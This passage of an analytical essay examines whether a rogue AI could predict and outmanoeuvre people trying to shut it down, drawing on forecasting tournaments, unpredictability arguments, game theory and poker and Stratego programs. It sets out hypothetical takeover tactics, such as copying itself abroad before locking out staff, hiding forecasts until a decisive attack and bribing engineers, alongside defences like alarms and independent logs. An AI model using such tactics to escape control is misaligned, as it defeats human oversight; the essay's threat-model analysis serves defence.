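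Landgrebe and Smith are more persuasive about copying a particular person. Some physicists hold that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simulation would have to start from the state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure, and that even a perfect copy of one brain would not predict the open world around it. This somewhat supports the idea that a rogue AI could not simulate the technician exactly. But it does little to show that the AI would need an exact simulation, since a partial model might be enough.

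Landgrebe and Smith also predict that if evaluators keep renewing their test material and withhold it from training, the results will show that machines cannot cope with what was absent from their training data. Forecasting tournaments come close to such a test, because nobody can train a program on the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet.

### How close people are to the ceiling

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out that a limit to prediction does not imply that people are near it. Weather forecasting may be quite near its limit. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range forecasts have improved roughly linearly, and guess that exponential growth in computing power has gone into a problem that gets exponentially harder. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* says weather forecasts become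 random at about 15 days, while Heninger and Johnson put the limit at about ten.

*How Feasible* cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which lists weather forecasters and chess masters among the professions that perform well, and parole officers, court judges and intelligence analysts, who have to predict people, among those that perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while parole officers get much less feedback. Experts may therefore predict people badly because people are unpredictable, or because the experts never had a proper chance to learn. If the second explanation is right, an AI could predict people better than they do.

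The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favoured the first explanation in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought that much of the error in such forecasts cannot be eliminated and that people are already close to the lowest error possible. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

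When they wrote, the evidence from tournaments supported them. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best AI forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters. A head-to-head score below zero means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored -20.03, with a 95% confidence interval from -28.63 to -11.41. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead, and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027.

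The next result was much closer. Between January and mid-April 2026, 173 bots entered a tournament on subjects ranging from elections to Tesla's deliveries, and ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. The bot team scored -1.25, with an interval from -4.87 to 2.37, so Metaculus could not statistically distinguish the two teams. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Individual professionals still looked stronger than individual bots, and nine of the ten had a higher total score than any bot.

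In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result on its own benchmark, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells their services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison all date from 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but its complaint is reasonable. A tie with forecasts that people made two years earlier is weaker evidence than a tie with people answering the same questions now.

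On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things such as the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. One man in Texas built the winning bot, and he estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours on it. The *Hindustan Times* article cautions that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the contest covered only four months. One forecaster at an AI company thinks that human judgment still has an edge in forecasts that span years, though nobody has been able to test this rigorously.

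These results don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI only matched professionals rather than meaningfully outperforming them, and most of the questions were not about geopolitics. But if people are close to the irreducible error, AI should now improve much more slowly, because it would be near the same limit. The next few tournaments should show whether its progress slows. The results already count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, although Landgrebe and Smith could reply that most events over four months resemble earlier ones.

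Comparisons with market prices suggest that forecasting accuracy is near its limit. ForecastBench includes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and gives its forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculates that of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than that price and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median forecast came close but did not clearly beat it either. That could mean that little predictable information remained, or only that the price already reflected what these forecasters knew. One developer of AI forecasting tools did turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market, but this was among the best returns in that market's history and may have been largely due to luck.

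There are also reasons to expect further progress. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company explains that he changed his mind about AI within a year. He now thinks the bots still have room to improve, because they make mistakes that look fixable, such as failing to read certain web pages. Developers can also give a bot the feedback that parole officers lack. They can show it only the information available before a past event, score its forecast, and repeat this as often as they like, provided that no hint of the outcome leaks in.

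Most people forecast far less accurately than the professionals. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Superforecasters are also slow and expensive. A forecast from them can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company offers a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. A single bot working at that speed could make about a thousand forecasts in a week. A rogue AI no more accurate than the best people would therefore still have a large advantage over a committee with time for only one forecast.

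A hostile planner, though, mainly needs conditional forecasts, such as what the staff would do if it locked them out and what they would do if it left the doors open. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought that AI had improved since but was still behind the top superforecasters. The planner's questions are harder still because the staff are its opponents and have good reason to do what it doesn't expect, whereas hardly anyone would move the price of oil to spoil an AI's forecast.

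## Whether people can make themselves unpredictable

Suppose the technician can cut the power from a switch in the basement or one on the roof, and the system has time to lock only one of the doors. It locks the one it predicts she will use. If she can work out its prediction, she can go to the other. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, used this idea to argue that some human choices are impossible to predict, however much anyone knows about the person.

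### Doing the opposite

Scriven imagines a predictor and a person who wants to prove it wrong. He needs three conditions.

Condition 1: She chooses rationally between at least two options and could take any of them.

Condition 2: She would rather surprise the predictor than take her favourite option. If *ū_i* is what option *i* is worth to her when the predictor expects it, and *u* is the extra value of surprise, then

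$$u > \max_i \bar{u}_i - \min_i \bar{u}_i$$

Condition 3: She knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

If she valued the basement at 10 and the roof at 7, because the roof is a longer climb, surprise would have to be worth more than 3. Suppose the predictor's information correctly implied that she would go to the basement. She has the same information, so she would reach the same conclusion and go to the roof, which would make the prediction false. Scriven concludes that the information must imply either a wrong prediction or none at all.

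Reversing its prediction doesn't help the predictor, because she can copy the reversal too. However many times it does this, she does the opposite of its final prediction. Scriven doesn't deny that her choice has a cause, but he thinks that people could only explain the choice afterwards and could not have predicted it.

Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the argument has a hidden premise. The predictor has to work out what she will do, including any calculations she makes about the predictor, and she has to work out what the predictor will conclude, including any calculations it makes about her. So the more one of them calculates, the more the other has to. Scriven assumes that both can finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

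For example, suppose she can do a billion steps of calculation before she has to choose a door. A predictor that can do several billion could follow her reasoning to the end and see which door she picks. She wouldn't have time to reproduce its prediction, because that would take her several billion steps too. If she could do a hundred billion steps, she might defeat this predictor, but a larger one could still predict her.

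Lewis and Richardson therefore accept that for any predictor, there could be a person able to defeat it, but they also think that for any person, there could be a predictor able to predict her. Scriven's conclusion, that there could be a person whom no possible predictor could predict, doesn't follow. Giving the person unlimited time wouldn't rescue the argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time too. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, both would then go on calculating forever.

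This puts the technician at a disadvantage, because outguessing the system becomes a contest of computing power. Scriven also points out that it is simple to program a computer to defy predictions. If the staff tried to predict a rogue AI's behavior from information it also had, the AI could work out their forecast and do something else. His method would probably give a superintelligence much more protection than it would give people.

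### Forecasts that reach their subject

More computing power doesn't help a predictor that has to reveal its forecast to the thing it is predicting. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone tells the box which light it is going to flash, and it flashes the other one. Anyone could build such a box from ordinary parts, and nothing about it is random. Yet no predictor could tell it the right color, even with unlimited time and a complete wiring diagram, because the prediction is one of the causes of the flash.

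A bystander who hears somebody tell the box "green" can predict red, so the box is perfectly predictable to anyone who doesn't have to tell it the prediction. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) takes a similar view, denying that such cases bear on whether deterministic systems are predictable. They do limit what a predictor can truthfully announce to something that reacts to announcements. Ismael expects this limit to matter very little for tide forecasts and a great deal in social life. For example, published election forecasts influence who turns out to vote.

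Ismael also argues that no predictor inside the universe could know everything that determines a future event. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km in a second. An event in the data centre one second from now could therefore depend on something that is now almost 300,000 km away, and the system can't yet have received any signal from it. This rules out perfect prediction, but the system could still predict well, since nothing that far away is likely to affect which door the technician picks.

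### Devices that predict each other

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert has proved a more general limit. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, defines an inference device as a pair of functions, *X* and *Y*, of the whole history of the universe, *u*. *X* is the device's setup, which includes the yes-or-no question it has to answer. *Y* is its conclusion, which is 1 for yes and -1 for no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is some setup *x* that guarantees a correct answer to the question "does Γ equal γ?":

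$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; Y(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Gamma(u) = \gamma \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The definition covers observation, memory and control as well as prediction. The device can reach its answer by any method, as long as the answer is right.

Wolpert proves that for every device there is something it can't infer. Suppose you ask a device, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because it didn't answer no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because it did. The proof holds even if the device has unlimited computing power and the universe has no chaos or quantum effects.

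Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot both infer each other, provided that setting up one never restricts how the other can be set up. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) gives an example in which Bob is asked whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob will answer no. If Bob correctly says yes, then Alice says yes, which is wrong because Bob did not say no. If Bob correctly says no, then Alice says no, which is wrong because Bob did say no. So at least one of them must be wrong.

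These theorems are about guaranteed correctness. Wolpert calls his definition worst-case because the device must be able to answer whichever relevant question a malicious demon might choose. A predictor that fails this standard could still be right about the technician nearly every time. Wolpert accepts that the limits are often irrelevant in practice, since people usually want to predict particular things. He shows that for any single quantity, there is a possible device that infers it.

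The theorem about two devices also allows prediction in one direction, so it doesn't guarantee that the technician can stay unpredictable to the rogue AI. In a group of devices whose setups don't restrict one another, at most one can infer all the others, and that one could be the AI. If the AI could always infer the technician's conclusions, the theorem would imply that she couldn't always infer the AI's. Wolpert shows that there would then be at least three yes-or-no facts that she could not infer.

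### A forecast that stays secret

A hostile system has no reason to reveal its forecasts. The encyclopedia entry *Self-Prediction* suggests that a predictor would not defeat its own forecast if it were in a dungeon or on a distant planet and couldn't tell the subject in time. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, also accepts that a forecast in a predictor's memory can be correct as long as the predictor doesn't reveal it. Ismael's box can react only to a forecast that somebody feeds it, so it can't thwart one that is kept secret.

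Scriven designed his argument to hold even if the forecast is kept secret, because the person works it out herself. But to do that she has to know what information the predictor is using, so hiding that information may defeat her. If there is a hidden camera in her office, for example, she may work out the wrong forecast, do the opposite, and end up doing exactly what the predictor expects.

Wolpert's theorems hold even if no device shares its conclusions, because the questions are about what Bob and Alice conclude, not what they tell each other. But a system deciding which door to lock doesn't need to answer every question about its own future answers.

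The system has to act on its forecast, and Rummens points out that this may reveal the forecast. If the technician finds the basement door locked at noon, she knows where the system expected her to go, and she can climb to the roof instead. The system would do better to wait until she is on the basement stairs and then lock the doors above and below her. Scriven advises a predictor that has secretly acquired information to save it until the stakes are high, because using it may warn the opponent. A rogue AI that planned one decisive attack could follow this advice.

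### How well people imitate a coin

Scriven's other suggestion is to choose at random, which doesn't require the technician to know anything about the predictor. If she has *n* equally likely options, the predictor is right only one time in *n*, so it is wrong half the time with two options and 90% of the time with ten. If she could outguess it every time, she would gain an extra *u*/*n* on average, which shrinks as the number of options grows.

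Scriven thought that people without a randomising device could fairly easily invent a mental or physical procedure as unpredictable as a roulette wheel. This is plausible for a physical procedure, such as using the last digit of a banknote's serial number, but much less so for a mental one. In psychology experiments, people who try to write down a random series of heads and tails usually switch between the two too often and avoid long runs. A hundred tosses of a real coin have about an 80% chance of containing at least six heads or six tails in a row, but few people would write down a run that long.

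Even a crude predictor can exploit this habit. If someone switches 60% of the time, a machine that always predicts a switch will be right 60% of the time, with no other information about the person. It could do better by also learning when that person tends to switch.

In 1953 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a machine that tries to guess whether a person will choose left or right. The machine scores a point for each correct guess and the person scores one for each wrong guess, as Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) explains. Shannon built it from relays at Bell Labs, as a simplified version of a machine by his colleague D. W. Hagelbarger.

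Shannon's machine looked at whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had changed his choice between them. These three yes-or-no facts make eight situations. For each one, the machine recorded whether the player then repeated his choice or changed it. If he had reacted the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine guessed that he would do so again. Otherwise it guessed at random. A player who usually changed his choice after losing twice would soon start to lose more often, perhaps without knowing why.

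Shannon's memo, quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, describes the machine as closer to Edgar Allan Poe's method of play than to that of John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory. In Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins all his classmates' marbles at a guessing game by judging how clever each opponent is. He expects a simple boy who has just won a round to change his choice in the next, and a slightly cleverer boy to think that changing would be too obvious. A player who follows von Neumann's theory chooses in a way that makes this kind of insight useless.

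Boing Boing calls an online version of the game very difficult to beat, although its method is more than 70 years old and involves only eight situations. A modern system could look for far subtler patterns. But Shannon's machine needs a number of rounds to learn, and the technician may have to choose only once. For a single choice, the system would have to rely on information about people in general and about her past.

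### Matching pennies

Shannon's machine essentially plays matching pennies. Two players, a guesser and a chooser, each secretly place a penny heads or tails up. The guesser wins 1 from the chooser if the coins match and loses 1 to the chooser if they differ. The table gives the guesser's gain.

| | Chooser plays heads | Chooser plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser plays heads | +1 | -1 |
| Guesser plays tails | -1 | +1 |

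If the guesser is right with probability *q*, the average gain per round is

$$q \times 1 + (1 - q) \times (-1) = 2q - 1$$

A predictor that is right 70% of the time therefore gains 0.4 a round, or about 400 over 1,000 rounds. Now suppose that the chooser tosses a fair coin and plays whatever it shows. Let *g* be the probability that the guesser plays heads. The chance of a match is

$$g \times \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - g) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

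If the chooser tosses a fair coin, the chance of a correct guess is one half whatever *g* is, so the guesser's average gain falls to 0. After 1,000 rounds, luck will usually put the guesser no more than about 60 ahead or behind. A superintelligence would do no better than Shannon's relays, because knowing about the chooser would not help it predict a coin toss, just as it would not help it infer a random cryptographic key. Programs that play poker and Stratego also randomise their choices to make them harder to predict.

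A hardware random number generator does the same job as the coin. It measures physical noise, such as tiny fluctuations in an electric current, and turns the measurements into random bits. Ordinary software usually calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, so a system that learned the starting value could reproduce all of them. Someone who follows a coin or a hardware generator can make unpredictable choices even if her own brain isn't chaotic.

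She does have to follow it. Suppose that the technician ignores the coin two times in five and does what the system expects. The system is then right every time she ignores the coin and half the time when she obeys it:

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

This takes it back to 70%. A person might be tempted to toss again whenever the coin picked the long climb to the roof, and the system could predict that too.

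She also has to hide the toss from the system. If she tosses the coin in front of a security camera, the system can see the result and lock the door she is going to use before she reaches it. A hardware random number generator plugged into one of the data centre's computers would be even worse, since the system could read its output or replace it. An ordinary coin in a room without cameras is probably better.

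### The value of a game

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. The value of such a game is the average result that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Let *A_ij* be the average result for the player when she picks option *i* and the opponent picks option *j*, and let *p_i* be the probability with which she picks option *i*. The value is then

$$v = \max_p \, \min_j \, \sum_i p_i A_{ij}$$

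She chooses the probabilities that give her the best worst-case average, which is called the value of the game, *v*. In 1928 von Neumann proved that her opponent can also play in a way that stops her from averaging more than *v*. The value of matching pennies is 0. In the two-door case, the value is a 50% chance of cutting the power, if both switches work and she can try only one door. If she chose a door without flipping the coin, a system that could predict her 70% of the time would reduce her chance to 30%.

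Sometimes the best way to randomise is with unequal odds. Suppose the basement switch always works but the roof switch works only half the time. If she goes to the basement with probability *p*, her chance of success is *p* if the system locks the roof and (1 - *p*)/2 if it locks the basement. Both equal one third when *p* is one third, so she could roll a die and go to the basement only on a 1 or a 2. A fair coin would guarantee her only 25%, because the system could lock the basement every time. She should use the better switch less often because the system has more reason to guard it.

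Randomising can also mean missing a chance to exploit a predictable opponent. If the system always locked the basement out of habit, she would do better by going to the roof every time than by rolling the die. But she would have to be sure of the habit, and the system might have let her see it to lure her to the roof. Rolling the die gives her a guarantee that holds even against a clever opponent.

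The technician may gain more by adding options than by choosing well among the ones she has. Scriven gives a Cold War example in which the Soviet Union might bomb either of two American cities, and the United States can concentrate its defences on only one. Those defences have a 75% chance of stopping an attack on the right city. If the attacker chooses at random, the defender's chance of stopping the attack is 50% × 75%, or 37.5%. If the attacker chooses at random among five cities, the defender's chance falls to 20% × 75%, or 15%. Similarly, five working switches behind five doors would raise the technician's chance from 50% to 80%, if the system could still lock only one door.

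Scriven also recommends concealing the list of options. A hidden breaker would help in this way, because the system can't guard a switch it doesn't know about. But the benefit would come from her knowing something the system doesn't. The coin couldn't provide that, because she can use it only to choose among options she already has.

If all those options are bad, choosing among them at random won't help much. Suppose the system has copies in three other countries, so cutting the power here would stop it only one time in a hundred. With two equally good switches, the value of the game falls from 50% to 0.5%. Even if the system locked the wrong door every time, her chance of stopping it would be only 1%.

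## Whether a planner needs to predict its opponent

The technician's choice of door hardly matters when the AI has copies abroad, because failing to predict something ruins a plan only if the plan depends on it.

### Decisive secrets and robust plans

Call a secret decisive if hiding it materially lowers the planner's chance of success. To measure this, suppose the secret fact is true and compare the planner's chance when it knows the fact with its chance when it doesn't:

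$$D = S_{\text{known}} - S_{\text{hidden}}$$

Before the system in the data centre has copied itself anywhere, it might have two plans. It can lock the staff out and stay where it is, or copy itself abroad before locking them out, at the risk that somebody notices. The table gives invented chances of success.

| Plan | No hidden breaker | Hidden breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Lock out the staff and stay | 95% | 5% |
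| Copy itself abroad first | 85% | 85% |

If the breaker exists and the system knows about it, the system copies itself and succeeds 85% of the time. If it doesn't know, it probably stays and succeeds 5% of the time, so *D* is 80 percentage points. But if it copies itself for some other reason, *D* is zero, even though the breaker is just as well hidden.

A defence can be strong without depending on a secret. If the staff have already cut the only cable to the outside world, the system can't copy itself out, whether or not it knows about the cut.

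Staying put requires a correct guess about the building. Copying is a robust plan, which means that it works across most of the things the planner does not know. Robustness has a price, in this case 10 points if there is no breaker. If *h* is the probability of a hidden breaker, copying is the better plan when

$$0.85 > 0.95(1-h) + 0.05h, \quad \text{or} \quad h > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

A system that gives the breaker a probability of 1 in 10,000 would not copy just to guard against it. But copying also protects against the staff taking an axe to the cables or ringing the electricity company. Copying is worthwhile if the system believes there is more than about an 11% chance that the power will be cut somehow, even if it has never thought of a breaker.

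### Poker without seeing the cards

Games of hidden information show how well robust play can do against people who know things the program doesn't. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and bet on who will have the better hand once five shared cards are dealt. A much smaller betting game shows why neither player has to know the other's cards.

There are 100 chips in the pot. The first player is equally likely to hold a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and only she knows which. She can bet another 100. The second player then either folds, giving up the pot, or calls, putting in 100 of his own. She always bets with a winning hand, so she only has to decide how often to bluff with a losing one. The table gives her average gain in chips.

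| She bluffs with a losing hand | He always folds | He always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 100 |
| Half the time | 75 | 75 |
| Always | 100 | 50 |

If she bluffs half the time, she averages 75 whatever he does, so she doesn't need to predict him. He can also protect himself without seeing her cards. If he calls at random half the time, her bluffs win 100 as often as they lose 100, and she can't average more than 75 however she plays.

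These two strategies form an equilibrium, so neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In a full game of poker, where the players take turns in each position, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy at worst breaks even on average. In practice such a player wins, because opponents lose chips through mistakes, whether or not anyone foresaw them.

Full-size poker is far too large to solve exactly. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, put the number of decision points at 10^161. Their program, Libratus, first played against itself to solve a simplified version that left out most possible bets, so it might treat a bet of $101 as one of $100. Later in a hand, when fewer possibilities remained, it computed a more detailed strategy in real time.

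Earlier programs did this by assuming that the opponent had been following the program's own precomputed strategy. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe, because an opponent can exploit the assumption by playing differently. A safe method looks for a strategy that leaves the opponent no better off than before, whatever she holds and however she plays. Brown and Sandholm tested both methods on small versions of poker in which they could calculate exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses than a perfect strategy would when each faces the opponent that does best against it. The safe method cut exploitability by more than a factor of four in every game. The unsafe method cut it even further in one game but increased it nearly tenfold in another.

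This directly compares a plan that needs a correct guess with a robust one, and relying on the guess sometimes worked. Libratus still used the unsafe method once in a hand, when it first reached the third round of betting. With the safe method, small errors in the program's estimates of what the opponent's hands are worth can do only limited damage. Brown and Sandholm prove that if those estimates are off by at most Δ, the program's exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than it could have been.

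In January 2017 the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading professionals. According to Communications of the ACM, the professionals' basic strategy was to find its weaknesses. *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* describes them studying together throughout the match. One of them, Jimmy Chou, called the search for weaknesses taxing in a video that GeekWire quotes. The professionals tried unusual bet sizes because Libratus's answers to those were the least exact. Each night Libratus selected the sizes they had used most that were also furthest from the ones it had studied, and a supercomputer worked out proper replies. Sandholm said it patched the top three holes each night. Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead.

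Libratus barely tried to learn the professionals' habits and exploit them. Brown and Sandholm explain that a program that departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent's mistakes can usually be exploited in return. Libratus used the professionals' bets only to find gaps in its own strategy, and the repairs would have worked against any opponent. The professionals had to use a weakness many times to profit from it, and each use made a repair more likely. People who needed to exploit a hostile system's blind spot only once would not have this problem, though they also would not have tested the exploit beforehand.

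### Forty hidden pieces

A poker player can hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards, whereas in Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. According to Physics Today, a player who knows more private information than the opponent can often have the advantage even with fewer pieces. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind reported that its program had reached the top three on the largest online Stratego platform, but the best human players were still stronger.

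Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that their Stratego program, Ataraxos, has now overtaken top human players. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played it 40 times and won twice.

Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself. A second network learned to estimate, from what a player can see, what the opponent's hidden pieces are likely to be. Before each move, Ataraxos draws many possible arrangements from this network, plays each candidate move forward from them, and averages the results. It then raises the probabilities of the moves that did well and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. This favours moves that do well across many possible arrangements, without the program having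 to settle on one arrangement. During the series this took about 1.26 seconds a move.

The program based its estimates of hidden pieces entirely on games against itself, so it had no model of Niemeijer. He knew that its strategy would not change, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned $100 for each win on top of a fee. Vincent de Boer, himself a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. Still, 20 games against one man are a limited search for weaknesses, and the flaws in superhuman Go programs show that beating a champion does not prove a program is hard to exploit.

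Similar results exist for other games. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present the first superhuman program for a form of chess in which players can't see the whole board. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents one for an online wargame in which each player sees only the squares next to their own territory and wins by capturing the enemy's general. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play, without further training.

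Straka and colleagues also looked inside the network and found one component that seemed to track the enemy general. When the program played itself, after the armies had met but before the general was visible, this component pointed to the correct one of 64 areas on only 32% of turns, although it was within one area on 79%. The program could play very well while often failing to pinpoint the general, whose location is the most important fact in the game.

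The same program lost 67 of its 256 games against the player the game's community considers the best ever, and 18 of 50 against another leading player. Hidden information helps the weaker side because it leaves more room for luck than ordinary chess does. These win rates would be good odds for people facing a rogue AI, but they may not carry over, because both sides in these games begin with equal forces and the human players could lose one game and start the next.

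### Where the guarantee ends

An equilibrium strategy protects a player only in a two-player zero-sum game, and adding a third player can remove that protection. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss fair coins, everyone breaks even on average and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But two of them can secretly agree to show the same side as each other, picked at random each round. The third then pays 2 in half the rounds, an average loss of 1 per round, whether or not he keeps tossing his coin.

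Brown and Sandholm chose two-player poker partly because it rules out such collusion. Among many governments and AI systems, alliances could form for or against a rogue AI, and an equilibrium strategy would not guarantee the AI anything against them. The AI could treat everyone else as one opponent and look for a plan that was safe against that opponent, but there might not be a good one.

Programs can still win without a guarantee. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) says that a later program, Pluribus, won at six-player poker, and that Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, reached the top 10% of an online league. It says Cicero's creator described the program as human-level but not clearly better than the best players. Diplomacy depends on persuading other players to cooperate, which is closer than poker to what a rogue AI would have to do.

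Prediction also matters more when both sides can lose. If a system threatens to black out a city unless the staff restore its network connection, the blackout may be as bad for the system as for the staff. Whether the threat works depends on what each side expects the other to do. The system has no strategy comparable to bluffing half the time that would make the staff's reaction irrelevant.

The most serious limit is that Ataraxos knew the rules. Niemeijer's pieces were hidden from it, but it knew that there were 40 of them and exactly what each type could do. The technician's breaker is more like a forty-first piece that the rules don't mention. Sokota and colleagues say their methods suit problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. Straka and colleagues could check their simulator by replaying 10,000 real games and confirming that every square matched on every turn,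 but nobody could check a simulation of a government that way.

When an opponent made a bet later in a hand that Libratus's simplified game left out, the program computed a new reply. In tests, this reduced exploitability by more than a factor of ten compared with rounding the bet to a size already in that game. But every such bet was legal, and the program had the rules that determined its exact effect. These games are therefore good evidence that a planner doesn't need to identify which of many possibilities is true, but much weaker evidence about possibilities it has never considered.

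### A plan with 100 steps

Possibilities that the planner has never considered could add up. Suppose that a takeover takes 100 steps, all of them necessary, and that each has an independent 1% chance of failing because of some fact the system doesn't know. The chance that the whole plan works is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so it fails about 63% of the time. If each step fails 3% of the time, the plan succeeds only about once in 21 attempts. A system that was right about 99 things in 100 would be far better informed than any general or minister, and its plan would still probably fail.

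This is a better argument than the one that relies on the breaker, because it doesn't require people to find a blind spot, know which step will fail, or keep any particular fact secret. They can also lengthen the system's plan, for example by requiring a second person's approval for sensitive actions. If each step has a 1% chance of failing, every 69 extra steps halve the system's chance of success.

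But the calculation assumes that the system cannot recover when a step goes wrong. Let *c* be the fraction of failures that it notices in time and gets round. Its chance of success is then

$$\big(1 - 0.01(1-c)\big)^{100}$$

| Failures it recovers from | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

People routinely complete projects of more than 100 steps because they notice when a delivery is late and order from somebody else. To recover from a failed step, a system must notice the failure and have either a second attempt that might turn out differently or another route to the same result. Repeating the attempt is useless if the cause hasn't changed, as when a system still lacks the key to a door. If each step in a 100-step plan failed 1% of the time, and had a second route that failed 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, only one step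 in 10,000 would fail both ways, and the plan would work 99% of the time.

The 1% risks may not be independent either. If all 100 steps depended on the same unknown fact, they would succeed or fail together, and the plan would fail only 1% of the time.

The opposing case is strongest for steps that the system cannot take back. A failed attempt to bribe an engineer, for example, may reveal that somebody is bribing engineers. If ten of the hundred steps are like this, each with the assumed 1% chance of failure, the system still fails about 10% of the time, even if it always recovers from failures in the other ninety. Nobody knows the real failure rate per step, and the 10% figure depends on it. Still, the calculation suggests that ignorance would hurt a hostile planner most in actions that it can take only once and cannot hide. People could reasonably concentrate on turning as many of its steps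 as possible into actions of that kind, using alarms and independent logs that it can't erase.

### Friction

Adam Elkus draws on military history to defend a similar view in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the bad information, breakdowns and accidents that make war much harder than it looks on paper. Elkus thinks that in stories about AI takeover, only the human side suffers from friction.

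Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it with a small circle and depended on other people to tell him how Ukrainians would react. Informants, spies and senior officers each told the next person up what that person wanted to hear, so Putin badly underestimated the resistance. A rogue AI without a body would depend on people even more. Elkus imagines that swindlers would take its money and much of its data would be fake. He also notes that Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to trick the software that manages them into raising prices.

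Putin's plan depended on correctly guessing how Ukrainians would respond, and his power made his guess worse because nobody dared to contradict him. An AI might avoid that mistake by comparing its informants' claims with each other and with what it could observe directly. But its accomplices would still have reasons to lie, and its intelligence wouldn't protect it if all its sources had the same reason.

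Yet the plan's failure did not defeat Putin. His forces were still fighting when Elkus wrote, more than a year later, because a large state has reserves. A rogue AI with many copies and plenty of money might also survive a failed plan, but it might not if it were running on a single machine.

Friction also hinders the people trying to stop the AI. Elkus says that American public health bodies, despite enormous resources, couldn't get the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. He takes this as evidence that a superintelligence would struggle to control people, but it is equally good evidence that governments would struggle to organise people against one. If an emergency response has ten necessary steps and each independently fails 10% of the time, the response works only about 35% of the time. Elkus accepts that his objections don't decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

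The forum essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that a system would only need to make slightly but consistently better decisions than any combination of people opposing it, and would not need perfect foresight. Its example is a team video game in which every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. A player 12,000 points above an average field would win with odds of 3^8, or 6,561 to 1. The player could do this by making fewer mistakes, without knowing what any opponent was about to do. But the teams in the example are the same size and start on the same map.

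### Starting from a losing position

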